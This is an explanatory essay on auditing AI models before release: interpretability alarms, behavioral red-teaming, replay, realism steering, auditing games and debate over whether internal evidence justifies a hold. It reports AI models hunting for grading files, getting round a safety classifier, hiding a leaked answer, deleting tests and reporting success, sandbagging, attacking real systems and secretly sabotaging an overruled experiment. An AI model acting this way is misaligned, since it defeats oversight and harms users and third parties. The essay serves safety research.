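Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's training shows how auditors can narrow a huge number of readings to a few cases for people to review. Anthropic chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts including deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) by comparing pairs of texts that differed in the relevant concept. It flagged sampled transcripts at the 99th percentile, and a tool based on Claude sorted these into clusters. After removing the benign clusters, it filtered the rest for notable behavior, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

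In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for scoring files, and it eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model was working on a task in a web browser, decided its tools were inadequate, and used the computer's application finder to run commands directly. Features for "security bypass" and stealthy investigation were active as it did so. A reader could have seen the problem in either transcript, so the features were useful mainly for picking out which transcripts to read.

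In a third, less obvious episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, yet a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented internally as moral ones. Reading the model's internal features had exposed a fault in the training task, which a developer could fix without first deciding whether the model had a bad tendency.

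Filtering can also discard real problems. Anthropic has measured this in a separate system that monitors transcripts of internal use. The first stage flags about 1% of the traffic, and the second discards 95% of those flags, leaving researchers about 50 transcripts to review each week. When staff planted five transcripts from a security exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage kept four. The system also failed to surface two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. The hypothetical auditors have only 30 flagged transcripts, so they can read them all.

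### Check the reading

Anthropic has used most of the following checks in some form. The order, from cheap to expensive, is inference.

The auditors should rerun the detector on the saved snapshot and text, which should give almost the same reading. If it doesn't, someone may have mixed up two snapshots or made a software error. The auditors can then have the model review the same code from scratch to see whether the feature becomes active again.

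**Auditors should check what else activates the feature** by reading a wide range of the passages on which it is active. They can also check which other directions it resembles. Anthropic compared an "unsafe and risky code" feature with its directions for emotions and found that the ten most similar were all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The resemblance was slight, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but it was one reason to think that the feature encoded disapproval as well as a topic.

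**The flag should be compared with results from a control set.** When the verbalizer found signs of evaluation awareness in staged audits, Anthropic also ran it on 465 transcripts of real internal coding. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed such signs, while 7.6% of the audit turns showed evaluation awareness in some form. The verbalizer therefore did not report evaluation awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic cautioned that false readings might be more common in higher-stakes real work.

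Auditors also have to apply the same exclusions to both sets. Suppose they set aside nine of the 30 hypothetical alarms because those come from passages about masked passwords. They can't compare the remaining 21 with the original expectation of ten, because some calibration alarms have harmless causes too. If the same exclusion removes six of the ten, they should compare 21 with four, which still leaves more alarms than expected.

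The earlier part of a transcript can sometimes serve as a control for the later part. In one episode, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, but its search query was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. The general topic had stayed the same, so it can't easily explain why these features became active.

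**Auditors should try a second method.** Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness and found that it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic was more confident in the cases that both tools flagged. In the hypothetical case, suppose the verbalizer's output mentions leaving a problem out of the review for eight of the 21 remaining transcripts, and for one of 21 similar reviews that triggered no alarm. That supports the reading, though both tools could still be responding to the same wording.

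Disagreement between the verbalizer and the autoencoder is harder to interpret. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, but no autoencoder feature indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the right feature. That may be correct, but an auditor could use the same reasoning to dismiss any detector that finds nothing. Running the autoencoder on text that openly discusses graders would show whether it has such a feature.

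Steering can test whether an internal direction causes a behavior. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue them with various directions added to its activations. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Directions for frustration and paranoia made them less common. An auditor who looked only at the directions' labels would probably have predicted the opposite.

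Testing only one steering strength can also mislead auditors. In an episode where the model hunted for credentials, weakening the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the hunting because the model tried ordinary methods instead, and strengthening it reduced the hunting because the model refused to go on. In some other settings, a moderate increase produced more misconduct and a larger one produced less. Auditors therefore need to try several strengths, both weakening and strengthening the feature. They also need to steer with unrelated directions, since steering can disturb a model regardless of what the direction represents. If, in the hypothetical case, small changes did nothing and large ones made the reviews incoherent, the auditors still wouldn't know whether the state affects the reviews.

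Auditors should check earlier snapshots of the model, because an alarm that first appears late in training suggests a more recent cause. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before misconduct and had both the original pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often, but concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. However, the start of a transcript may have made the pretrained model more likely to misbehave. Anthropic also found that a feature's effect on behavior often changed during training, so the same reading in two snapshots may not indicate the same effect.

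The developer should search the training data. Anthropic had trouble tracing changes in behavior to particular internal features, but a text search for key phrases and commands sometimes found training data that had rewarded very similar actions. A match gives the developer something specific to fix, but finding no match proves little, because a model can carry a habit over from tasks that look quite different. If the hypothetical auditors found training tasks that rewarded short code reviews, they could test whether the model had learned from them to leave out problems it had noticed.

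### The blocked permissions flag

In one episode, Mythos Preview was writing a script and tried to include a setting that would switch off permission checks. A safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions, blocked the attempt. The model acknowledged that the block was right, and a "policy violation" feature was active at the time. It then planned to omit the setting but leave a place for it in the script, with a comment telling the user to add it at launch.

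Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as the model wrote that comment, though the text mentioned none of them. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, and that the model did not regard this as wrong. The verbalizer's text from the moment of the first block included the phrase "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern" and described leaving the setting to the user as the right call. An auditor who saw only the features might conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong and was hiding it.

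The opening summary of the same system card is less careful. It lists what appears to be this episode among attempts to cover up rule violations, and says the white-box evidence indicates that the early versions knew their actions were deceptive. The narrower reading fits the evidence better here, because the model had openly described the workaround in a comment to the user.

Even so, the verbalizer's text doesn't clear the model. The text may be inaccurate, or it may accurately describe an excuse. In the episode with the leaked answer, the verbalizer described momentum toward self-justification while a feature for rationalizing theft was active. Auditors could learn more by repeating the task with a message saying that the script must not enable the setting by any route. If the model still built a place for the setting into the script, a misunderstanding about what was allowed would be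 a much weaker explanation.

The immediate response did not depend on an answer. The classifier also blocked the workaround, and the model then wrote a clean script. The hypothetical developer can likewise require second reviews of code before learning why the feature is active. On the fifth day, with 21 alarms still unexplained, the hypothetical owner extends the hold on release and asks the behavioral testers to look for problems that the model notices but leaves out of short reviews.

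## How do investigators try to make the problem show up in behavior?

The hypothetical testers can now look specifically for problems that the candidate notices in code but leaves out of a short review. They try to reproduce this failure through targeted red-teaming, which means searching for realistic inputs that provoke it. If they succeed, the developer can measure how often the failure happens and check whether a fix works, without settling what the feature represents. If they fail, how informative the result is depends on how good the search was.

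### Turn the reading into a prediction

To test a label such as "concealment," investigators must first state what the model would do if the label were accurate, on which inputs, and how often compared with another model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, for example, an AI investigator used interpretability tools on a model with an unknown quirk and guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often. The investigator then confirmed the guess by testing the model's responses.

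The hypothetical testers could predict that, given code with a serious flaw, the candidate will find the flaw but omit it from a short review, and will do this more often than the previous release. To avoid counting honest oversights, they should count a failure only when the transcript shows that the model found the flaw, for instance by running a test that exposed it. They also shouldn't use the "concealment" feature to decide which reviews are failures, because the test is meant to check the alarm that feature raised. A model can notice a flaw without leaving any trace in the transcript, so the testers also need to measure how often it reports a flaw in a long review but omits it from a short review of the same code, although this is weaker evidence.

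Testers should write the prediction down before they see any results, so that they can't later call whatever they find a success. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They froze their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the data from real use.

Investigators can have an AI agent build the behavioral test. In 88% of runs, tests built by one of Anthropic's agents distinguished a model with a planted behavior from one without it. The failures were mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviors, and an occasional omission from a code review is probably both subtle and rare.

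### Start from the inputs that set off the alarm

The failure may already have happened, so the easiest test is to check past reviews. In the hypothetical case, engineers can re-review the code behind the 21 unexplained alarms, along with code from 21 similar reviews that triggered no alarm, without knowing which is which. Suppose they find that five of the 21 reviews with alarms and four of the 21 without left out something small, such as a confusing variable name, and that no review in either group left out anything serious. That result gives no sign that the alarm marks bad reviews, but 21 reviews is a small sample.

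The testers can then run the detector over a larger pool of past reviews, collect those with the highest readings, and change one thing at a time. They might remove the length limit, make the flaw more serious, or have the author of the code press for quick approval. A second model can write the variants, which is similar to the approach that worked best in AuditBench. If omissions appeared only under a tight length limit, the model might be leaving out whatever it ranked lowest. Omissions would be more worrying if they appeared when the author wanted approval and the model had plenty of room to mention the flaw.

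This search finds the inputs that activate the feature most, but the model may misbehave on other inputs. Testers should therefore also add cases where a model inclined to hide problems would have the most reason to do so, regardless of the detector's reading.

### Resample from just before the suspect action

To resample, investigators keep a real transcript up to a chosen point and have the model write the rest many times. The continuations show how often the model repeats what it did in the original. Investigators can also edit the evidence in the part they keep to find out what the behavior depends on.

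Anthropic used this method in its alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told the exercises were offline, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. If that belief explained the attack, clearer evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. When Anthropic edited such evidence into the transcript, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous.

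Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it knew was real, was more responsive, going ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Resampling can also show that a good outcome was luck. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the resampled runs.

Where testers cut a transcript affects the result, because a model tends to continue in the direction the transcript has already taken. Anthropic reports that an outside partner gave models an AI research transcript that already contained small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage, but this is little evidence about whether either model would start it. The hypothetical testers could cut each transcript at two points, before the model opens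 the code and before it writes the review. They would also have to insert a serious flaw into the code, since the engineers found none.

Resampling covers only situations that have already come up, so investigators can also build new scenarios with the same structure. For example, Anthropic built a misconfigured exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

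### Replay real work

Replay starts from ordinary sessions instead of suspicious ones. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, kept everything up to a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used automated graders to check for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check their forecasts. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

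When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI also covers with deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. However, for GPT-5.4 the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

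The worst prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 20 times higher. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the replay environment and the real one, so a low rate in replay does not rule out a much higher real rate.

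Replays have a large advantage when evaluation awareness is a concern. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of every type of conventional test as a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real traffic.

Agents are harder to replay because their commands change files and servers, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm under investigation. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of each command, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model, acting as judge, tried to tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. The basic simulator fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript,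 a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With these additions, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, about as often as if the judge were guessing.

Code review suits this method fairly well, since a reviewer mostly reads. The hypothetical testers replay 3,000 past review requests with realistic flaws inserted into the code. They find no case in which the model identifies a serious flaw but leaves it out of its review. On the weaker measure, the candidate's short reviews omit about as much as the previous release's.

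### Suppress evaluation awareness

Some of those inserted flaws may still look planted. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always state. Realism steering means steering a model to suppress this awareness during a test.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived three directions from matched pairs of prompts. The pairs for the first direction contrasted an agent that recognizes a test with one that doesn't, the pairs for the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the pairs for the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. Anthropic then ran its automated behavioral audit while subtracting each direction from the model's activations at about a tenth of their typical size, roughly the limit before the model's output became strange. As a control, it also steered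 with directions unrelated to alignment, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

With steering, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misbehavior scores rose moderately, though they stayed below the unsteered scores of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Cooperation with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, rose less. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering.

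This is modest evidence that the model's honesty did not depend on recognizing a test. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model and did not use steering in its most realistic audits, where the model had real tools on isolated computers. Anthropic also has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It cites a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues as some support for realism steering in general, but says nobody has shown that the method works in Anthropic's own settings.

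The rise in misuse is also ambiguous, because the features that make a request look contrived often make it look harmful too. Subtracting the model's recognition that a request is contrived may therefore weaken its recognition that the request is harmful. Investigators could check this by asking the steered model whether each request is harmful. If it no longer recognizes the harm, its cooperation is better evidence of lost judgment than of a hidden willingness to help.

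Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behavior either. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory whose staff had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20, more than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. A model like that might misbehave less if it were less aware of being evaluated.

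### Fine-tune to draw out hidden abilities

Training a model further on a few correct examples can reveal an ability it isn't using, since so few examples rarely teach a difficult skill from nothing. In the sandbagging game, this exposed only one of the two sandbagging models.

The hypothetical testers could train copies of the candidate and the previous release on 50 thorough reviews, then give both new flaws to find. If the candidate went from reporting 60% of the flaws to 90%, while the previous release went from 60% to 65%, the candidate had probably been leaving out flaws it could find. The testers still wouldn't know why. Training on short reviews might have taught the candidate that people wanted only the main points, and the new examples might have corrected that.

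Anthropic did no task-specific training when it measured how well Mythos Preview could pursue a secret side task, so it could not rule out that the model, which probably recognized the tests, was sandbagging. Anthropic argued that the obvious method, training the model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning, would be misleading because it would make the model better at evasion than it would realistically be. It thought it would be more informative to train a hidden goal into the model and see how well the model kept it secret during realistic work.

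### How often audits find a planted flaw

A failed search is reassuring only if similar searches usually succeed. Researchers estimate how often they do by running auditing games such as the sandbagging contest. In the best-known early game, published in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and tried to make it hard to discover. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it.

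An AI investigator later played the same game and won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often lost because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigator, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model than either figure suggests.

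Another agent, which Anthropic built to search broadly for misconduct, found seven of ten flaws that researchers had planted through a model's instructions. Anthropic later described this result as involving no human participation, but a person had to review the many possibly concerning transcripts the agent produced. The agent missed the flaw closest to the hypothetical case, a passive kind of sandbagging that could pass for ordinary weakness.

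In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to withstand an audit, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 starting instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the models. The auditor identified all five correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be one.

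The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had produced clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and its scores for single transcripts nearly always flagged them, but this evidence disappeared in summaries of thousands of transcripts. The person found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Testers looking for a rare failure should read the worst cases before any averages.

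The most recent exercise that Anthropic had reported by April 2026 went worse, because the audit missed the bug-writing model organism. Anthropic had chosen a behavior that would be hard to find but had not trained the model to deny it. The company pointed out that such a flaw would cause no harm as long as its staff kept using models the way they did then. A new tool could make the flaw harmful without any change to the model.

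All these results depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found that black-box audits were more successful on models that talked more readily about their bias (correlation 0.79). Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) questions the measured benefit of auditing tools for this reason.

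### When the search creates the failure

A long enough search can make almost any model look bad. Suppose a sound model accidentally writes one review in 2,000 that looks like concealment. A search through 10,000 prompts would turn up about five such reviews, and the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%. The problem gets worse when testers keep rewriting the prompts that come closest to a failure. They may end up with a prompt that practically requires the model to leave out flaws, such as a request for a one-sentence review of a file with four serious ones.

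Lynch and colleagues warn about this in their own work, since they searched for interesting failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they were testing. A low rate for a model might mean only that they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would provoke it. They ran each final scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behavior recurs but too few to rank the models.

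Testers can fix this by running the same search on a model they believe is sound, with the same number of attempts and the same freedom to rewrite prompts. Reusing the prompts that worked on the candidate would be unfair, because the testers shaped those prompts around it. They should then rerun the most effective prompts for each model in fresh sessions and compare how often the problem appears. Suppose that in 9 of 200 fresh runs the candidate finds a flaw but leaves it out of its review, that the previous release does the same in 8 of 200, and that all 17 cases come from prompts that demand a one-sentence review. The testers have learned that such prompts can lead either model to omit flaws, but they haven't reproduced the problem that the audit flagged in the candidate.

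The comparison can fail if both models share the flaw, perhaps because both learned from tasks that rewarded short reviews. It is also hard to be sure that any model is sound. One of the benign models in the study by Treutlein and colleagues gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The auditor could not substantiate any other clear sabotage and put the chance that the model was a saboteur below 50%. In a real audit, someone would have followed up on the false report.

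### What a clean result rules out

If *n* independent sessions show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures when the failure rate is *p*, equal to 5%. For the 3,000 hypothetical replays, the limit is about 0.1%, which would allow up to about 100 failures a day if customers ran 100,000 sessions a day.

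| Clean independent trials | Highest compatible rate | Failures per day in 100,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Even these limits are optimistic. If the grader recognizes only 80% of failures, the limit for 3,000 trials rises to about 0.125%. If the testers made their 3,000 trials by lightly rewording 30 requests, and the outcome depends only on the request, they effectively have only 30 trials and a limit of almost 10%. The tests also have to resemble real use. If the hypothetical replays understated the true rate as badly as OpenAI's did for calculator hacking, the limit would be about 2%. If the failure depends on something that never occurs in the tests, no number of trials can establish a limit on its rate.

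Behavioral testing still misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misconduct at about 0.003%, which by the same arithmetic takes about 100,000 clean conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for that afterwards, although this doesn't help with dangers that arise only with a new tool or ability.

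### When to stop

Given these limits, testers can reasonably stop once the failure recurs in fresh runs, on inputs that a real user might plausibly send, and clearly more often than in the comparison model. This stopping rule is an inference, not published practice. More examples may help whoever has to fix the problem, but the hold no longer depends on them.

Before testing begins, the developer should choose the highest failure rate it can tolerate, so the testers know when to stop if they find no failures. If it could tolerate ten concealed flaws a day across 100,000 daily sessions, the testers need 30,000 clean trials. If a single failure could be catastrophic, no practical number of trials is enough, and the testers should tell the owner of the hold at the start.

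More trials are useful only if the method can find this kind of flaw. The testers can check this by training a model organism to leave problems out of 1% of its short reviews, then giving it to colleagues who don't know which model has the flaw. If the colleagues miss it, the testers should change the method before adding trials. Each method should get a fixed budget, and the owner should extend it only when someone has a new prediction to test.

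In the hypothetical case, the colleagues find the planted flaw within 400 trials. The testers spend their whole budget on the candidate, including runs with evaluation awareness suppressed, and find only the one-sentence reviews. They stop and report a limit of 0.1%, but warn that the planted flaw did not depend on whether the model thought anyone was checking. The lead auditor still has 21 unexplained alarms.

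## If the problem never shows up in behavior, is the internal finding enough to stop a deployment?

After the targeted search, the hypothetical auditors still have 21 unexplained alarms and have found no bad review. On the illustrative figures, the candidate has about a 3.5% chance of concealing problems if the behavioral tests would catch 80% of such flaws, and about 13% if they would catch only 20%. Chances of this size can justify a temporary restriction that causes little disruption. Researchers disagree about whether internal evidence alone will ever lead to a more disruptive step, such as withdrawing a model.

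### Greenblatt's argument

In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that an internal finding alone probably won't be enough. Evidence is legible if other people can understand it and check it for themselves. Withdrawing a model, or moving a large share of a company's resources to safety, is costly, so anyone who wants to do it has to convince many people, most of whom don't study model internals. Greenblatt predicts that evidence from internals will not convince them unless they can also see the problem in something the model did.

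In the main example, researchers train an extra component to report honestly what a model knows, and it reports that a certain action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. People examine the action and listen to an explanation but still can't see the harm. Greenblatt doubts that the report would lead to a strong response, even if theory and experiment strongly supported the tool. The same problem would arise with a deception probe that fires more often when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape.

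If both premises hold, internal tools help produce legible evidence mainly by leading investigators to behavior, such as an input on which the model does something plainly bad. The argument also implies that once a model's harmful actions are too subtle for people to understand, even with good explanations, the model could act badly without leaving evidence that would convince them.

Greenblatt allows several exceptions. Internal evidence could be enough if the model's behavior directly supported it, for example if investigators could read malign reasoning inside the model and that reasoning predicted what it did. It could also be enough if the developer had promised beforehand to act on a particular internal finding. If someone enforces that promise, nobody has to win an argument after the finding appears. The promise could be a binding contract, in effect a bet between people who are more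 and less worried about misalignment.

Internal evidence has other uses that don't require broad agreement. Staff who believe the alarm can watch the model more closely, as long as this takes few resources, and researchers can use the detector to study ways of removing the flaw. The evidence can also help explain a bad action that people have already seen, though Greenblatt expects it to play only a supporting role.

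These exceptions matter a lot to the hypothetical developer, because a second review of each piece of code takes few resources and can be ordered by a small group. The argument is much stronger against a permanent stop, which a company's leadership, investors and customers might all resist.

### Replies on the Alignment Forum

On the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish and debate, one commenter on the essay doubted that anyone was planning to rely on internals alone. The commenter expected that if a good probe fired, investigators would do more work and either turn the reading into legible evidence or learn that it was a false alarm. That fairly describes how an investigation should go, but in the hypothetical case the investigators have done the extra work and reached neither result.

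Another commenter thought the conclusion was probably right but thinly supported, and suggested looking at what had moved people to act on tobacco, climate change and ozone-damaging chemicals. Greenblatt conceded that the essay should have spelled the argument out. Two participants also disagreed about whether behavior itself persuades anyone. One recalled that Google's Gemini had told a user to commit suicide and thought the incident had changed little. The other replied that policy people in Europe cite it when they argue for holding AI companies accountable.

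A more hopeful reply compared internal alarms with EEG recordings of the brain. Doctors sometimes treat a patient because of a recording alone, because certain patterns have been linked to later illness. Researchers might likewise show that a probe's readings correlate with recognizable misbehavior, and then rely on the probe when they can't judge the behavior directly. Greenblatt agreed that such a record would make later alarms more convincing, but perhaps not much more unless the tools had found real misalignment in production models many times. The published tests are far from that, since most use flaws that researchers planted.

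The skepticism may also be about today's tools. One commenter pointed out that people who now dismiss a deception feature that activates on questions about biological weapons may know that such features are unreliable, and might react differently to a better-tested tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to expect more of interpretability. Greenblatt reads him as thinking that definitive evidence of scheming would come mainly from tracing the computations inside a model.

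### Incriminating one action

Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has a more modest goal, "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserted a security hole into monitoring code, the team would use internal tools, along with other methods, to find out whether the model was scheming or confused, because the two require very different responses. The team can do this with enough evidence about that one action, without understanding the whole model or showing that it contains no deception.

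This approach suits tools that are good at suggesting explanations but poor at giving complete or precise ones. It also answers part of Greenblatt's objection, because the investigation starts with a visible action. For the same reason, it helps less with a model that has done nothing wrong. The hypothetical auditors could apply it to the five flagged reviews that left out something small, and ask whether the model had noticed each problem and why it said nothing. They might learn that the model treats confusing variable names as a low priority, which would explain those five reviews but leave 16 alarms unexplained.

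*When can we trust model evaluations?* defends behavioral tests as a way to measure what a model can do, but argues that judging its alignment probably requires some understanding of how it works. If both this view and Nanda's doubts about interpretability are right, as they could be, no available method can certify that a model is aligned, and the developer has to decide under uncertainty whichever evidence it prefers.

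### A definition that does not require behavior

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* defines misalignment in a way that can include a flaw nobody can see. The report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines it as a hidden property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.

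Under the definition, "misaligned computation need not be observable", so a model that behaves well can still be misaligned. If a model schemes during a single forward pass (one run through its layers to produce one token), the computation counts as misaligned even when the resulting text looks harmless. Mowshowitz likes the definition but would also require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified on reflection, since there can be good reasons to break a rule.

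The hypothetical auditors know from the definition what they need to find out, but not how much evidence is enough. The first condition assumes a full understanding that nobody has and that may require tools that don't yet exist. The second is easier to investigate because steering can show whether an internal state affects the reviews.

Anthropic's overall assessment also relies heavily on behavior. It argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight undetected, partly because they do badly on tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with such capabilities might recognize the tests and hide its abilities, although the verbalizer results offer some reassurance. Much as Greenblatt would predict, Anthropic cited visible misconduct, in the form of recent cybersecurity incidents, when it raised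 its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### The open-box fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that the decision to use a model should not hinge on whether its internals can be explained. They consider such an explanation unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because a well-understood model might still have nobody monitoring it or answering for its mistakes. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains reach decisions, relying instead on exams, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw a license.

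Under a proposed approach called calibrated verification, an institution authorizes a particular use instead of a model in general. The use must have a defined domain, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each property scores 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 if not, and the lowest score decides the result, so strong interpretability evidence can't make up for missing monitoring. In the hypothetical case, an institution could authorize the candidate to draft reviews that a person checks, but not to merge code on its own.

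Konrad and colleagues cite a study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a clinical model's internals registered hazards and how often its output reflected them. They take this as evidence that understanding a model does not give people control over it. The gap also matters for the hypothetical auditors, because a model may register a problem and fail to report it without intending to hide it.

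They accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, but deny that this makes it a sufficient test for every deployment. Their argument is about whether good internal evidence should justify permission to deploy a model. An internal alarm is a reason to withhold that permission, and under their scheme a developer could list certain alarms among its triggers for withdrawal.

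The proposal depends on institutions doing the monitoring, and existing ones often don't plan for it. A review cited in the proposal found a prospective study of performance after release for only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Monitoring is also a poor safeguard when the first failure would be catastrophic.

### Belief and persuasion

Even if Greenblatt's prediction is correct, a decision-maker could still be wrong to ignore the alarm. A person should decide what to believe based on the detector's error rates, but a committee may not be persuaded if its members don't accept those rates or have a reason to resist the conclusion. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, made a similar distinction between finding deceptive AI and convincing others of the discovery.

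An executive can reasonably remain unpersuaded by the auditors. On the hypothetical auditors' figures, the internal readings flag 5% of sound models, and an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 18. A skeptical executive might think the readings flag 45% of sound models, in which case an alarm only doubles the odds. If both start from a 1% base rate and assume the behavioral tests catch 20% of flawed models, the auditors put the probability of a flaw at 13% and the executive puts it at 1.6%. More discussion of the 21 transcripts is unlikely to resolve this, because they disagree about how often the detector flags sound models.

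The auditors could narrow the gap by first testing the detector on models whose flaws are known to the organizers but not to the people running the detector, and by publishing its misses and false alarms. An executive who had already accepted those results would find it harder to reject the next alarm. The executive could still do so, as the commenter with the EEG analogy recognized, because an alarm is easier to dismiss when there is no bad behavior to explain away.

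### A decision rule

Suppose a full hold on the hypothetical release would lose 1 unit of value and, if the flaw is real, prevent 20 units of harm. By the rough test for imposing a hold, it is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 5%. At 13%, the hold prevents an expected 2.6 units of harm, more than the 1 unit it loses, so the developer should impose it. At 3.5%, it prevents an expected 0.7 units, so the developer should release the model.

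The disagreement is therefore about the tests' catch rate. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, holding the deployment is justified unless the tests would have caught at least 71% of models with this kind of flaw. If half of such flaws disappeared whenever the model classified a situation as a test, and the tests caught none of those but 80% of the rest, the overall catch rate would be 40%. The chance that a model that passed still had the flaw would then be about 10%, and the hold would be justified.

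This comparison leaves out cheaper restrictions. Suppose the developer could release the model but require a second review of all code, which costs 0.1 units and averts 15 of the 20 units of harm. The expected loss is the cost of the option plus the chance of a flaw times the harm that remains:

| Option | Cost | Harm left if flawed | Expected loss at 3.5% | Expected loss at 13% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
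| Unrestricted release | 0 | 20 | 0.70 | 2.60 |
| Release with second reviews | 0.1 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Full hold | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

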